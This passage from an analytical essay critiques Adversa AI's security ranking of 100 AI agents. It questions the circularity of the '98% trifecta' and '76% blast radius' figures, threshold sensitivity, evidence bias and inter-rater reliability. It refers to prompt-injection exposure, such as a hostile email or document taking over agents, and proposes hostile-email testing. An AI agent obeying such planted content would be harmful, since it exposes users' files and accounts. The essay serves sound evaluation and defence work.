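The 98% figure is partly a result of how Adversa AI built the list. Its inclusion rule favours products that use tools and act, and such products usually read outside content and have some way to send data out. If the company had also scored 50 pure chatbots without the trifecta, the share would have fallen to 98 out of 150, or 65%, without any product becoming safer.

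Adversa AI's documents define the third part of the trifecta in more than one way, and how circular the finding is depends on which definition is used. In the methodology, the third part is any default channel for sending data outside. In the structural findings, Neelou and colleagues present the 98% figure with the third part defined as the ability to execute tools. Under that definition, the finding nearly restates the inclusion rule, since tool use is one of the properties that qualify a product for the list.

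The finding is still informative, because the rule doesn't require access to private data. A product that used tools only on public information could have qualified without the trifecta, but only two products qualified without it. DeepSeek must be one of them, because Adversa AI gives every product with the trifecta an attack surface score of at least 4.8, and DeepSeek's is 3.72. The result suggests that companies rarely build agents that lack one of the three parts.

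Adversa AI checks whether a product has the three capabilities but not how well its defences contain them, so its 98% figure doesn't show that one document could take over that share of agents. The company also picked its 100 products to cover ten classes, so the figure can't be generalised to all agents in use.

### Tool execution and the 76%

Neelou and colleagues also report that tool execution alone explains 76% of the variance in blast radius, which is how much damage a product could do. But in its own summary, Adversa AI attributes the 76% to the combination of whether an agent executes tools and whether it does so in a sandbox.

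With either wording, the predictor overlaps with the thing it predicts. Blast radius is a weighted sum of six factors. Code execution and network access each count for 20%, and file access, credentials, autonomous action and access to deployment systems for 15% each. Under code execution, a product gets 1 point for a sandboxed interpreter and 3 for a full command shell. A product that runs code outside a sandbox therefore has a larger blast radius by definition.

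To see how large this overlap could be, suppose someone used the code execution factor to predict the total, and all six factors varied equally. If the factors were uncorrelated, code execution would still explain about 24% of the total's variance, because it is part of the total. If every pair of factors had a correlation of 0.7, it would explain 77%.

So a figure like 76% could arise just because products that have one power tend to have others. A product that can run shell commands, for example, can usually read files and reach passwords too. This overlap supports asking about code execution early in a purchase, but it isn't independent evidence about damage, because nobody measured damage.

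"Tool execution" also can't mean the same thing in both headline findings. Help Net Security says the list splits into agents that execute tools and a second group that doesn't. If 98 of the 100 products execute tools, that second group contains at most two products. In the 76% finding, the term presumably means something narrower, such as running code.

The selection of products probably lowered the share of variance explained. Adding 50 chatbots with no tools and a blast radius of 1 would put many more products at the bottom of both measures, which would normally raise that share. The same inclusion rule can therefore inflate one headline result and weaken another.

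A proper test would measure damage without using the scoring guide. Testers could give every product the same hostile email, record which files and accounts the attack reached, and then check how well tool execution predicted the damage.

### A headline that depends on a fifth of a point

According to Neelou and colleagues, only 11% of the products are both capable and well defended. These products fall in the quadrant called Fortified Leaders, which requires an attack surface of at least 5 and a defence score of at least 7. Another 33% have strong defences but an attack surface below 5, and 16% fall below both thresholds.

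So 49 products have an attack surface below 5. Only two of the 100 products lack the trifecta, and all the others have an attack surface of at least 4.8. At least 47 products must therefore have an attack surface between 4.8 and 5.

If Adversa AI had drawn the line at 4.8 instead of 5, at least 31 of the 33 well-defended products just below 5 would have become Fortified Leaders, and the headline figure would have been at least 42% instead of 11%. Adversa AI chose 5 to mark exposure beyond the minimum that comes with the trifecta, and says it did not fit the line to produce a particular spread. Even so, anyone reporting the result should include the threshold, because moving it by 0.2 can nearly quadruple the figure.

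Another odd effect of the 4.8 minimum is that it slightly improved the score of ChatGPT's agent mode, even though the rule is meant to flag danger. The product had a calculated attack surface of 3.80, which the trifecta rule raised to 4.80. Because the product's defences score above 7, the formula produces a higher composite when the attack surface is larger, so the composite rose from 5.20 to 5.28.

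### Products that nobody has studied

The products that Adversa AI leaves out for lack of public security evidence are probably newer, smaller or made by more secretive companies than the ones on the list, so they are unlikely to be a random sample.

Among the products that remain, a serious published vulnerability adds 2 points to the relevant attack surface factor, while a lack of published vulnerabilities subtracts nothing. Two identical agents can therefore get different scores if researchers have examined only one of them. Neelou and colleagues acknowledge this and advise buyers to treat a product with no published vulnerabilities as unexamined rather than safe. The advice is sound, but buyers can't apply it to products left off the list for lack of evidence.

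The evidence rules affect defences even more. A control can earn 3 points if outsiders can verify it, 2 if the vendor documents it in technical detail, and 1 if the vendor only claims it. Suppose an agent with A = 6 and B = 7 has five excellent controls.

| What the public can see | Defence score | Composite score |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence that outsiders can verify | 15 | 11.36 |
| Detailed vendor documents | 10 | 8.64 |
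| Vendor claims only | 5 | 5.91 |

The agent is the same in all three rows. The ranking mixes how well a product resists attacks with how much its maker publishes, because Adversa AI wants to reward openness. Buyers have good reason to distrust claims they can't check, but a ranking that combines the two doesn't measure security alone. The top score is also above 10, although Adversa AI describes the scale as running from about 1 to 10.

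The finding that 83% of claimed defences are not publicly verifiable means that public evidence supports only 17% of the defence points Adversa AI awarded. It doesn't show that the other controls fail. The unverifiable share may well be higher across the whole market, because the list leaves out the products with the least evidence.

A benchmark can reduce this bias with little effort by naming the products it dropped. Buyers may otherwise assume that a missing product has no known security problems. An entry such as "can send email and read files, not scored because no public evidence exists" would give them a reason to ask the vendor questions.

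### Two raters and forty candidates

Before publishing a list, its compilers should check whether a second person applying the same rule would produce the same list. Adversa AI uses an automated series of AI stages to collect evidence and calculate scores. Two AI reviews, one from the perspective of an architect and one from that of an analyst, then check each score against its evidence. People review the flagged results and approve the final list. These reviews can catch mistakes, but they check a finished score instead of scoring the product again from scratch. The company acknowledges that two raters working in parallel may reach different base scores.

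The checks don't catch every error. The profile of ChatGPT's agent mode gives a composite score of 5.28, which matches the formula, but the commentary on the same page gives 3.78. Four of the six labels in the earlier table also don't match the reading guide. Recalculating every number from the published inputs just before release would find errors like these.

For the AI Agent Index, Staufer and colleagues had at least one other researcher review every entry. They found discrepancies in 37 of 1,350 fields (2.7%) and settled them by discussion. The rate is low, but people tend to disagree with an entry less often when they review it than when they fill in a blank form themselves.

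For inclusion decisions, two people should work separately and record their verdicts before they talk. Suppose they judge 40 candidates, with these invented results:

| | Second rater includes | Second rater excludes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First rater includes | 22 | 4 | 26 |
| First rater excludes | 4 | 10 | 14 |
| Total | 26 | 14 | 40 |

They agree on 32 of the 40, or 80%. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, because both raters include most candidates. Each includes 65% and excludes 35%, so two people deciding at random in those proportions would agree 0.65² + 0.35² of the time, or 54.5%. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the raters filled:

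κ = (0.80 − 0.545) ÷ (1 − 0.545) = 0.56

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. By common rules of thumb, 0.56 is moderate, which is rather poor for a rule meant to decide what belongs on a list. The estimate is also imprecise because there were only 40 candidates, with a rough 95% interval of 0.29 to 0.83.

Kappa depends on the mix of candidates as well as on the rule. If both raters had included 30 products, excluded two, and disagreed on the same eight, they would still have agreed 80% of the time, but kappa would have been 0.22. Compilers should therefore publish the four counts along with kappa.

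The disputed products can change the results substantially. Suppose 11 of the 22 jointly included products (50%) lack a sandbox. Adding all eight disputed products would raise that share to 63% if none of them had a sandbox, or lower it to 37% if they all did. A benchmark could include this range next to its headline figure.

Looking at why the raters disagreed also helps. Four disputes in each direction suggest that neither rater is stricter overall. If most of the eight disputes concern one question, such as whether fetching a web page changes external state, the compilers should rewrite the clause that covers it and try the new wording on new candidates, because reusing the same 40 would partly test whether the raters remember their discussion.

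### The record to publish

Readers need more than the finished list, because most of the decisions Staufer and colleagues made were rejections. They judged every candidate as of the same date and fully documented the ambiguous ones before deciding. They also archived the web pages they relied on, so readers can check an entry after a company rewrites its documentation.

A useful record has a row for every candidate, including the rejected ones. These examples are invented:

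| Candidate | Verdict | Reason | Date and configuration | Recheck if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office assistant | In | Its model can send email and move meetings | 1 December 2026, paid plan, default settings, mailbox connected | Approval settings or connectors change |
| Study planner | Out | It remembers exam dates but has no tools | 1 December 2026, free plan, default settings | It gains a calendar or email connector |
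| Skill marketplace | Out, audited separately | It distributes skills but doesn't run them | 1 December 2026, public site | It adds an assistant that can buy or install |
| Sales assistant | Disputed, then in | One rater overlooked its access to customer records | 1 December 2026, business plan, default settings | Its access to records changes |

The configuration should include the model, if the vendor discloses it. The reason should give the clause that decided the case and the evidence for it, because readers can't check a decision explained only as "not agentic enough".

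In the AI Agent Index, "None found" means the researchers found no public information, "None" means they confirmed a feature was absent, and "Not applicable" means the question didn't fit the product. A security list that merged the first two labels would show a product with an undocumented sandbox as having no sandbox.

Each record should also include the versions of the rule and the scoring method. When Adversa AI moved its method from version 2.1 to 2.2, the minimum attack surface for products with the trifecta fell from 6.0 to 4.8 because the company had rescaled the formula. Someone comparing scores from the two versions could mistake that drop for an improvement in security. A change of method should therefore trigger a recheck, as a new connector or a changed default does.

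The record should state what kind of work produced the scores. SecurityWeek ran the headline "Security of 100 AI Agents Tested and Ranked", but Neelou and colleagues explain that the Quadrant is neither a penetration test nor a hands-on audit. "Rated from public documents" would have been accurate, and journalists are more likely to use such a phrase if compilers put it in the title or the first line.

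Finally, outsiders need a way to correct the record. Staufer and colleagues gave companies four weeks to comment before publication, but only 23% responded, and only four of the 30 offered substantive comments. Adversa AI's *Authors & Contributors* describes a form for submitting evidence-backed corrections and nominating new agents. Vendors have much more reason to report mistakes that lower their scores than mistakes that raise them, so corrections from vendors alone would push scores upwards over time. Compilers can counter this by rechecking a random sample of entries, including some that nobody has complained about.
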